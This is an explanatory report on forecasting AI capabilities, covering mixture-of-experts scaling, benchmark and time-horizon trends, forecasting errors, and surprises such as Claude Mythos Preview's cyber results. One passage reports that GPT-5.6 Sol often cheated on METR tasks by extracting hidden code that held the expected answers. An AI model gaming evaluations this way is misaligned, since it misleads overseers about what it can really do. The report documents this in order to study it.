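Every method here predicts results only on tasks that somebody has already chosen. Patel and colleagues' ranking formula comes closest to an exception, because it can rank models on a benchmark without any scores from it, but it still needs the questions and expert solutions. Nobody could have used these methods to discover that language models would make decent recommendation systems, which Ganguli and colleagues found by experiment.

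The methods also need some sign of the ability in weaker models. Newer methods can work with much fainter signs, since a model that scores zero may still be able to use a hint or assign a high probability to the right step, but they require a correct solution. A developer trying to catch up with the best models can get solutions from those models. The newer methods are less useful to the developer of the strongest model, who may care most about problems that neither people nor existing models have solved. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect it to become harder to build tests that have verified, readable solutions and that the best models haven't already mastered.

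Results from weaker models can also be misleading. Performance on Hindsight Neglect declined and then recovered. The simple power laws and S-shaped curves in these forecasts could not have fitted both phases, because they don't change direction. A forecaster who saw only the decline would have had no reason to choose a different curve.

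## Does anything special happen past a trillion parameters?

No published evidence shows that a language model gains anything special when its parameter count passes a trillion. Developers have built such models since 2021, and in recent comparisons some of them score below models well under that size. But nobody has published the experiment that could settle the question, which would compare otherwise equal models at several sizes above and below a trillion parameters. Parameter count is also less informative than it used to be, because trillion-parameter models now use only a small part of their parameters for any one token.

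### How a mixture-of-experts model works

In an ordinary transformer, each layer has attention heads followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Every token passes through all the parameters, so engineers call the model dense. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network in most layers with many smaller ones, called experts. A router, which is a small set of parameters, determines which experts process each token. Training shapes the router and the experts together, and nobody assigns the experts a subject.

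Mistral Large 4, a model that the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has 128 experts to choose from. A token passes through such a layer as follows:

1. The attention heads produce a list of numbers that represents the token and the text before it.
2. The router uses this list to calculate a score for each of the 128 experts.
3. The program runs the four experts with the highest scores, plus one shared expert that processes every token.
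4. It weights the outputs of the chosen experts by their scores, adds everything up and passes the result to the next layer, where another router makes a new choice.

Suppose a tiny model has four experts with scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and uses the two with the highest scores. In a common version of the method, the program rescales those two scores to add up to 1, so the first expert's output counts for 62.5% and the second's for 37.5%. The other two experts don't process this token, though they may well process the next one.

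The total parameter count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters the model uses for each token. Mistral Large 4 uses about 3.9% of its experts for each token but about 4.7% of its parameters, because attention heads and other shared parts are always active.

A router can start sending most tokens to a few experts, so the others learn little. *Every Activation Boosted* (Ling Team, 2025), the technical report on the Ling 2.0 models from the Chinese developer Inclusion AI, describes a remedy. During training, the program slightly raises the scores of underused experts and slightly lowers the scores of overused ones.

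Leaving some parameters unused for each token saves arithmetic but not memory, since the next token may use any of them. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, every example in Mistral's documentation runs the model on eight graphics processors.

### The arithmetic for Mistral Large 4

Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters in total. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* gives Mistral's figure of 49 billion active parameters at the preview on 6 October, while news.at cites about 52 billion from the documentation that came with the weights on 29 October. Mistral has not published the amount of training text. If it was 20 trillion tokens, the usual shortcut for training compute gives

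6 × (49 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 operations

A dense model of the same total size would need

6 × (1.05 × 10^12) × (20 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 operations

That is 21 times as much. Using 52 billion active parameters raises the first figure only to 6.2 × 10^24 operations. Either way, the hypothetical run takes about ten times the compute of Chinchilla. Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense 405-billion-parameter model from 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about six times as much as the hypothetical run.

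It is not obvious whether a scaling law should use a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count or only the parameters active for each token. For 20 trillion training tokens, the 2022 Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.86 for a dense model with 49 billion parameters and 1.80 for one with 1.05 trillion. A mixture-of-experts model with 49 billion active parameters and 1.05 trillion in total should fall between the two, because the extra experts help, but less than the same number of always-active parameters would.

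The Ling Team tried to measure how much they help. It trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and calculated

efficiency leverage = (compute a dense model needs) / (compute the mixture-of-experts model needs)

for the same loss. The leverage rose as the share of active experts fell, and it was also higher for larger training budgets. For the design of the Ling 2.0 models, the team's formula predicts a leverage of over 7. As a rough guide, then, the largest of them, Ling-1T, which has 51 billion active parameters, should perform like a dense model with about 360 billion parameters trained on the same text. That is well short of a trillion, and the estimate relies on the developer's own measurements.

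### Trillion-parameter models since 2021

| Date | Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Switch Transformer | Google | 1.6 trillion | One expert per expert layer |
| December 2021 | GLaM | Google | 1.2 trillion | 97 billion |
| March 2023 | PanGu-Σ | Huawei | 1.09 trillion | – |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
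| October 2025 | Ling-1T | Inclusion AI | 1 trillion | 51 billion |
| March 2026 | MiMo-V2-Pro | Xiaomi | Over 1 trillion | 43 billion |
| April 2026 (preview) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| June 2026 | LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 1.6 trillion | 48 billion |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| July 2026 (preview) | Qwen3.8 | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion |
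| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1.05 trillion | 49 to 52 billion |

Models with more than a trillion parameters existed before ChatGPT. GLaM had four times as many parameters as Gopher, a model from the same month, but took about the same compute to train. PaLM, a dense model with less than half as many parameters as GLaM, took about five times as much compute.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for their leading models, nor does Meta for Muse Spark or SpaceXAI for its recent Grok models. An often-repeated figure for GPT-4 is about 1.8 trillion, but OpenAI has never confirmed it. *How to update if pre training is dead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, estimates that training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 operations and that GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model from February 2025, took 100 to 200 times as many. The Kimi figure follows from the model's published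 active parameter count and amount of training text, but the GPT-4.5 figure is unconfirmed. Some of the strongest models may have several trillion parameters, or fewer than one trillion.

### Is the parameter count what matters?

The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA that beat GPT-3 on MMLU showed that a much smaller model can outperform a larger one if it is trained on more text. Smaller models also beat larger ones on both sides of a trillion parameters. When Mistral released the weights of Large 4, it published comparisons with other open-weight models, which anyone can download. The table shows four of the five models with scores on Terminal-Bench, FrontierCode and the Cyber Index. It omits Beam 1.0, which scored lowest on all three. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, FrontierCode checks whether a software project would accept the model's changes, and the Cyber Index covers finding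 and repairing security flaws.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 8 to 16 billion | 31% | 19.3% | 57% |
| GLM-5.3 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 40% | 17.8% | 36% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49 to 52 billion | 41% | 19.7% | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 21% | 17.3% | 41% |

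Kimi K3 is by far the largest of these four models on either count, but it comes last on two tests and third on the other. DeepSeek's model beats it on all three with a fifth of Kimi K3's total parameters. Mistral chose these tests to advertise its own model, and Kimi K3 might do better on others. Still, if parameter count mainly determined ability, even a biased selection of tests would be unlikely to produce this order.

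An early comparison at Google gives similar evidence. The largest Switch Transformer, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 87.7 on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage. A version with 395 billion parameters scored 89.6 and did about ten times as much calculation per token.

Total parameters matter when other things are equal. The Ling Team found that, for a given amount of training compute, models with a smaller share of active experts reached a lower loss. But released models usually differ in other ways too, so a buyer can infer more about a model's memory needs than about its abilities from a count of one trillion parameters.

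### Does a new kind of ability appear?

Mistral's results include one jump that might look like a threshold. In *Large 4*, Gerke reports the company's figures for AutomationBench, where a model has to carry out processes with many steps largely by itself. Mistral's previous model succeeded 6.3% of the time, and Large 4 succeeded 59.9%. Gerke adds that independent tests have yet to confirm the difference.

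The article does not name the previous model. If it was Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters with 41 billion active (Mistral, 2025), the total rose by 56% and the active count by only about 20%. Mistral had also spent ten months working on its methods and trained the new model extensively with reinforcement learning on tasks of this kind. Any of these changes could have caused the jump, and the small increase in active parameters is not the most obvious candidate.

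Abilities that once seemed to need great size have appeared in models with well under a trillion parameters. None of the five model families behind the 2022 list of emergent abilities reached that size. More recently, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 61% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified after Yu and colleagues trained it further. Nobody has named an ability that every tested model above a trillion parameters has and every smaller model lacks.

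There is also no theoretical reason to expect a threshold at a trillion parameters. Du and colleagues tied the start of progress to a level of pre-training loss, which models of very different sizes can reach. Muşat's proof concerns the number of layers, and developers can add a trillion parameters by adding experts, without adding layers.

### The closest thing to a controlled series

Ling 2.0 is the closest published approximation to the missing experiment. Its three models share a design in which each expert layer has 256 experts, and eight of these plus a shared expert process each token. The Ling Team trained them on 20 trillion tokens, followed by a shorter stage of training on longer texts and worked reasoning.

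| | Ling-mini-2.0 | Ling-flash-2.0 | Ling-1T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 16 billion | 103 billion | 1 trillion |
| Active parameters | 1.4 billion | 6.1 billion | 51 billion |
| Layers | 20 | 32 | 80 |
| Compute for 20 trillion tokens (6ND) | 1.7 × 10^23 | 7.3 × 10^23 | 6.1 × 10^24 |

The developers report that performance improved steadily on all tasks from the smallest model to the largest. This is evidence against a dramatic change in every ability at once, but three model sizes can't show much more than that. The total parameter count grows almost tenfold between the second and third models, so if a score jumped there, nobody could tell whether the jump happened at 150 billion parameters, 900 billion or somewhere in between. A smooth rise over three points could also hide a flat stretch followed by a steep one.

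Even if we knew where a jump occurred, it could have several causes, because Ling-1T has 2.5 times as many layers as the middle model and took more than eight times the compute. With only one run per size, a jump could also be due to chance, as Zhao and colleagues showed with small networks. The released models have also all been through post-training, and differences in how well that stage worked could create or hide a jump.

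A proper test would take a lot of computation. It could compare five models with totals of 250 billion, 500 billion, 1 trillion, 2 trillion and 4 trillion parameters, each with 5% of them active and 20 trillion tokens of training text. Training each model once would take about 4.7 × 10^25 operations in total, nearly eight times as much as Ling-1T. Training each ten times, to separate the effect of size from chance, would take 4.7 × 10^26, which is in the range of the unconfirmed estimate for GPT-4.5. No developer has a commercial reason to spend that much on testing whether a trillion parameters is a special threshold.

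A particular family of models, with its own text and training method, might well gain an ability abruptly near a trillion parameters, just as the GPT-3 family gained two-digit addition at around 13 billion. But the evidence gives no reason to expect other families to gain that ability at the same size.

### Are these models harder to predict?

The published evidence suggests that loss remains predictable at a trillion parameters, at least with a careful method. To prepare for Ling-1T, the Ling Team ran what it calls "wind tunnel" experiments. It trained five models with 500 million to 8 billion parameters, using earlier scaling laws to set each model's learning rate, batch size and amount of text, and extended the resulting line. The team claims that this predicts the final training loss to within 0.01. By comparison, going from Chinchilla to a hypothetical trillion-parameter model with 200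 times the compute lowers the predicted loss by 0.09 or 0.14, depending on the fit.

This is a long extrapolation, since Ling-1T has 125 times as many parameters as the largest wind-tunnel model. *Every Activation Boosted* reports that all five runs together took 35% of the compute needed to train Ling-mini on 400 billion tokens, which works out to about 1.2 × 10^21 operations. Training Ling-1T took about 5,000 times as many. The team mainly used the method to choose between designs, which only requires forecasts that rank the options correctly.

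Even an accurate forecast of a very large model's loss does not determine its test scores, and the same is true for small models. Forecasts get harder as the gap in size grows between the models they are based on and the model they predict. For example, predicting a trillion-parameter model from one half its size should be easier than predicting a 10-billion-parameter model from one with 10 million parameters.

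Very large models do have a practical disadvantage, because developers can rarely afford to train one twice and have fewer models of comparable size to learn from. Both problems apply equally to the most expensive model of any period, whatever its parameter count. GPT-3 had both in 2020, with 175 billion parameters.

### More ability without more parameters

Mistral continued reinforcement learning on Mistral Large 4 during the three weeks between its preview and the release of its weights. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41%, and it generated 30% fewer tokens. Mistral measured the preview score itself, so part of the increase may come from differences in how the tests were run. The model had 1.05 trillion parameters both times, so a plot of ability against size would show two different scores at the same size.

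OpenAI seems to have made a similar trade on a larger scale. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks such as coding and search. Every earlier GPT generation had used far more compute than the one before it. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI put more effort into post-training a smaller model.

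According to Epoch AI, developers used to use about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways of training models to reason that made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch AI estimates that, with these methods, a model can reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched by one with $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. The tenfold reduction is a rough figure from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

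OpenAI could have given GPT-4.5 the same treatment. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long, because post-training needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and OpenAI faced pressure from competitors. If so, GPT-4.5's size was a temporary disadvantage. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Transformer describes the Claude model as smaller, though Anthropic has not published its size.

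These are outside estimates of the compute used in the final training run, and they don't include a parameter count for either GPT model. The total cost of developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably using more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without saying how many parameters it has.

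The computing power a model uses while it answers further weakens the connection between parameter count and test scores. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter. If Mistral Large 4 writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, it uses about 10^15 operations, enough for a dense model with 1.05 trillion parameters to write 467 tokens. Users can choose low, medium or high reasoning on the same model, and the choice can change its score, as extra computing power did for o3 on ARC-AGI-1. A model with a fixed parameter count can therefore get different test scores depending on its reasoning setting and computing budget.

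## How well have forecasters anticipated the strongest models?

Size has become a poor guide to ability, so many forecasters plot the best models' scores against their release dates instead. These trends reflect everything developers change over time, including size, training text, post-training and reasoning time. Forecasters have used them to predict averages across many tests fairly well, but have done worse on individual tests.

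### An index made from 41 benchmarks

The best models usually master a benchmark within one to three years, and after that it can't measure further progress. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates which benchmarks are harder by comparing the scores of models that have taken several of the same ones, and a model gets a higher index value for doing well on the harder benchmarks.

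Epoch AI also fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which gives the score to expect from a model with a given index value. In a simple form, the curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ECI − d)))

where d is the index value at which a model gets half marks, and s is the steepness of the curve.

The highest index value has risen in a nearly straight line since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. OpenAI measured a rise of 16.4 points a year from August 2025 on its own version of the index, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

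Models a few points apart on the index can have very different scores on a single test. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 nano has an index value of 138.8 and scored 8% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A version of GPT-5 mini has an index value of 142.0 and scored 19%.

Under the formula, the average score across several tests can also change smoothly while the individual scores jump. For example, three tests might have the same steepness (s = 0.5) and difficulties of 147, 157 and 167.

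| Index value | 145 | 150 | 155 | 160 | 165 | 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 27% | 82% | 98% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Test B | 0.2% | 3% | 27% | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Test C | 0% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 3% | 27% | 82% |
| Average | 9% | 28% | 42% | 62% | 75% | 94% |

The average rises 13 to 20 points at every step. Test B goes from 3% to 82% while the index rises ten points, which takes eight or nine months at the current rate. Its score barely changes before that and has almost no room to improve afterwards. The average rises smoothly because the tests improve fastest at different times.

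A forecaster who knew d and s for Test B could use the index to predict the jump in scores, but nobody can estimate d and s while even the best models score near zero on it.

According to Epoch AI, the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning. If it now rises 14 points a year, it rose about 7 a year before. A forecast that extended the old trend from April 2024 would have been roughly 13 points too low two years later, nearly a year of progress at the new rate.

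### How long a task can a model do?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes.

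According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays people with relevant experience to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

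The horizon only roughly separates the tasks a model can do from those it can't. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates for 14 models on a larger set of tasks, which put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, which is between the other two estimates.

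Forecasts that assume different doubling times diverge quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024. By February 2026, a seven-month doubling time would have raised the horizon to 2.7 hours, a four-month one to 7.5 hours, and an 89-day one to about 18 hours. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. This result rules out the seven-month trend for this period but can't distinguish between the other two. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at the four-month rate.

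The intervals are so wide because METR has too few hard tasks. Its original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it can do. Suppose a model solves 80% of four-hour tasks and 60% of 16-hour tasks. Extending the curve to 50% gives a horizon of 28 hours. If the model solved 70% of the 16-hour tasks instead, the horizon would be about 140 hours. With only a few very long tasks, one or two lucky runs could make that difference. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

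Choices in the analysis also matter more. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. This change was small compared with the intervals. A bigger problem arose in June, when GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same basic setup, and found that the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating runs.

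Progress can also be uneven even when time horizons double steadily. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that each doubling in the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the apparently rapid progress of some earlier models may have come from moving through this range.

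Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress still looked exponential on some tasks that a program can check, but it was weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

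### Two tests that models mastered within months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. It belongs to the same series as the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Around the start of June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported a record of 1.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

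The September figure of 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that controls its tools and what it remembers between requests. With a second harness that preserved more of its earlier reasoning, the same model scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier scores, and that comparison may be imperfect because ARC Prize changed its standard prompt around June to encourage models to carry notes forward.

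By early June, the scores had risen one percentage point in about two months. The later jump came from new models, not just a better harness, and nothing in the first two scores pointed to it.

FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, took longer.

| Date | Model | Problem set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | Original | 5% to 6% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
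| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | About 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

Part of the rise in FrontierMath scores between spring and June came from corrections to the test. Epoch AI found errors in many of the problems, and in June it corrected 135 of them and removed 12. Digital Applied (2026) notes that scores rose across models while their ranking stayed similar, so correct answers were probably being marked wrong in the old version. If a fifth of a test's answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 80%. Measuring exactly how much of the rise from 38% to 97.6% came from the corrections would require running the same models on both versions.

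OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which might have inflated its models' scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems OpenAI hadn't seen and 25% of those it had seen, which is some evidence against this.

### Forecasts that were too low

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which people forecast the best benchmark scores for 2025. The median forecast was about right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, and fairly close for SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, which tests how well models operate a computer. It was 20 points too low for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems. Judging by the explanations some respondents gave, one likely reason is that they relied on a feeling that Cybench was hard instead of extending the existing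 trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) had previously underestimated progress on MMLU and two other benchmarks. The institute's newer panel forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming-contest problems. The median expert expected the best score in 2026 to be 14%, but GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems. Panelists disagreed widely, though, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

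Prediction markets did not do much better on FrontierMath. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year, and their median forecast was about 68%. GPT-6 Astra passed 90% four months later. The traders' error was smaller than it looks because the market counted scores on the corrected problems, and the corrections had raised every model's score. The market was also small, with 33 participants.

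Even forecasts that extended a trend could be too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* revisits a forecast that METR's longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, and the forecaster raised the estimate in case progress had sped up. A month later the forecast already seemed too low, but the size of the error was uncertain because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran up to 66 hours.

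### Forecasts that were too high

The best-known forecast of fast progress is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI systems that do more and more of the work of building their successors. The group later judged that AI had advanced in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, in the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 85% by mid-2025. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, noted in August 2025 that the actual record was about 75%.

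Another commenter in the same thread argued that GPT-5's result showed the scenario's fastest curve was wrong. On that curve, the 80% time horizon reaches 4 hours by the end of 2025, and GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Naam gives 4 hours as the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in the spring of 2026. METR had changed its tasks between the two tests, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the curve seems to have reached 4 hours a few months early rather than being completely wrong.

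On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the expected date for "weakly general AI" moved later, and in July 2026 it stood at August 2028. The question requires a single system to pass several tests, including a kind of Turing test and an old video game. The date therefore depends on whichever test takes longest to pass, and it can move later even while benchmark scores rise quickly.

By November 2026, the surprises again suggested faster progress. METR had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that METR found the company's version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI.

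The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Thezvi puts the result several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he describes how the AI Futures Project and other forecasters then moved their dates earlier.

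It is hard to say how much of this outsiders could have predicted. The estimate includes models that Anthropic hadn't released, and from public models alone one could still argue that the rate had hardly changed. Epoch AI found in simulations that its method could detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but only with access to the models' scores. Naam objects that part of the rise was Anthropic catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think greater spending and other inputs explain much of it.

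### What a rising score leaves out

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's coding agents completed its research tasks on their own in 2026. From March to October, success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. By kind of work, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Someone who had predicted the doubling exactly still wouldn't have known which of these jobs to give to agents. The average can also change because people may give agents harder work as the agents improve.

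Naam uses these results to argue that benchmark trends are badly misleading about real work. He estimates that agents at OpenAI are 80% reliable on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and agents at Google on tasks that take about 9 minutes. Horizons calculated from the ECI were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He adds that his figure for OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

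The gap is real, but its size depends on whose task times are used and how reliable the agents must be. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam mentions that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Using expert times could by itself reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. Extending that trend gives a horizon of about 15 minutes at 80% reliability, as Naam found, but roughly two hours at 50%.

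Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a similar result from November 2026. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores of any model. The ECI is built from benchmarks, so extrapolating its trend predicts only the abilities those benchmarks test.

Progress on one kind of test also doesn't show when scores on another will start to rise quickly. In an older example from Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a forecaster in 2013 might have estimated the speech-recognition scores of 2015 from the trend, but could not have told from the same chart that reading comprehension would start to improve rapidly after 2016.

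Pre-training loss would have been an even worse guide to the progress of the past few years. OpenAI recently published the losses of its main models, and thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being nearly three years apart. Between those two models, METR's time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Almost all of that gain must have come from post-training and from letting models reason before they answer. The losses may not be perfectly comparable, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between the two models and had little unseen text to measure them on.

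## What abilities and behaviour have surprised the developers of recent models?

Models have surprised even their own developers, with some of their abilities and with unwanted behaviour. Developers have a large advantage over outside forecasters because they choose how to train a model and can test it months before the public sees it.

These surprises have different causes. A new model may do something that no earlier model could. An old model may have had an ability that nobody had prompted it for in the right way. A model may also behave differently because developers changed its training or gave it new tools. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what people expected and how earlier models did on the same test, and often only one is on record.

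### A sentence that quadrupled a test score

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps, the model got 17.7% right when they asked for the answer directly. Then they added the words "Let's think step by step", let the model write out its reasoning, and asked for the final answer in a second prompt. The score rose to 78.7%. On the harder problems of GSM8K, it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

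Researchers already knew that worked examples helped large models with such problems, but people had to write those examples for each kind of task. Few would have guessed that one general sentence could provide much of the same benefit. The wording mattered, though. With "Don't think. Just feel." the model scored 18.8%, about the same as with no added sentence.

The model's parameters were the same for the low score and the high one, so researchers discovered this ability late because their testing was weak. Size also mattered, because smaller models gained little from the same sentence. The large model was mostly bad at solving arithmetic word problems without writing out its working, but a plot of its direct answers would have suggested that it was bad at these problems in general.

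Developers now train models to reason before they answer, which has closed this particular gap, but others have opened, mainly because a test result depends on how long a model may work. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models for dangerous abilities, limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in one set of cybersecurity tests and 100 million in another. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the institute acknowledges that the lower limit understates what models can do, and it expects scores to keep rising even beyond the higher one. Recent models gain the most from a higher limit, so a fixed limit understates their ability more than that of older models.

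### Claude Mythos Preview and computer security

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to selected organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" in cybersecurity skills over earlier models. With little human help, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and in many cases wrote working attacks that exploited them. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

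Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities are one of the better documented cases, because several earlier models have taken the same tests. The main independent result comes from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026). The institute built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over completely, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

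The average number of steps is better evidence than the completed attacks. If two models were equally good and three of their twenty attempts succeeded, the newer model would have all three successes about one time in ten. The institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, a result that is very unlikely to be luck.

The other comparisons in this table come from Anthropic and from two university benchmarks that Anthropic helped run on its models. All involve flaws that were already known and fixed.

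| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attack, average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Simulated network attack, complete in 10 attempts | 0 | 3 |
| CyberGym, reproducing a described flaw | 67% | 83% |
| ExploitGym, working attacks on 898 flaws | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, full control over the program in 41 cases | 0 | 21 |

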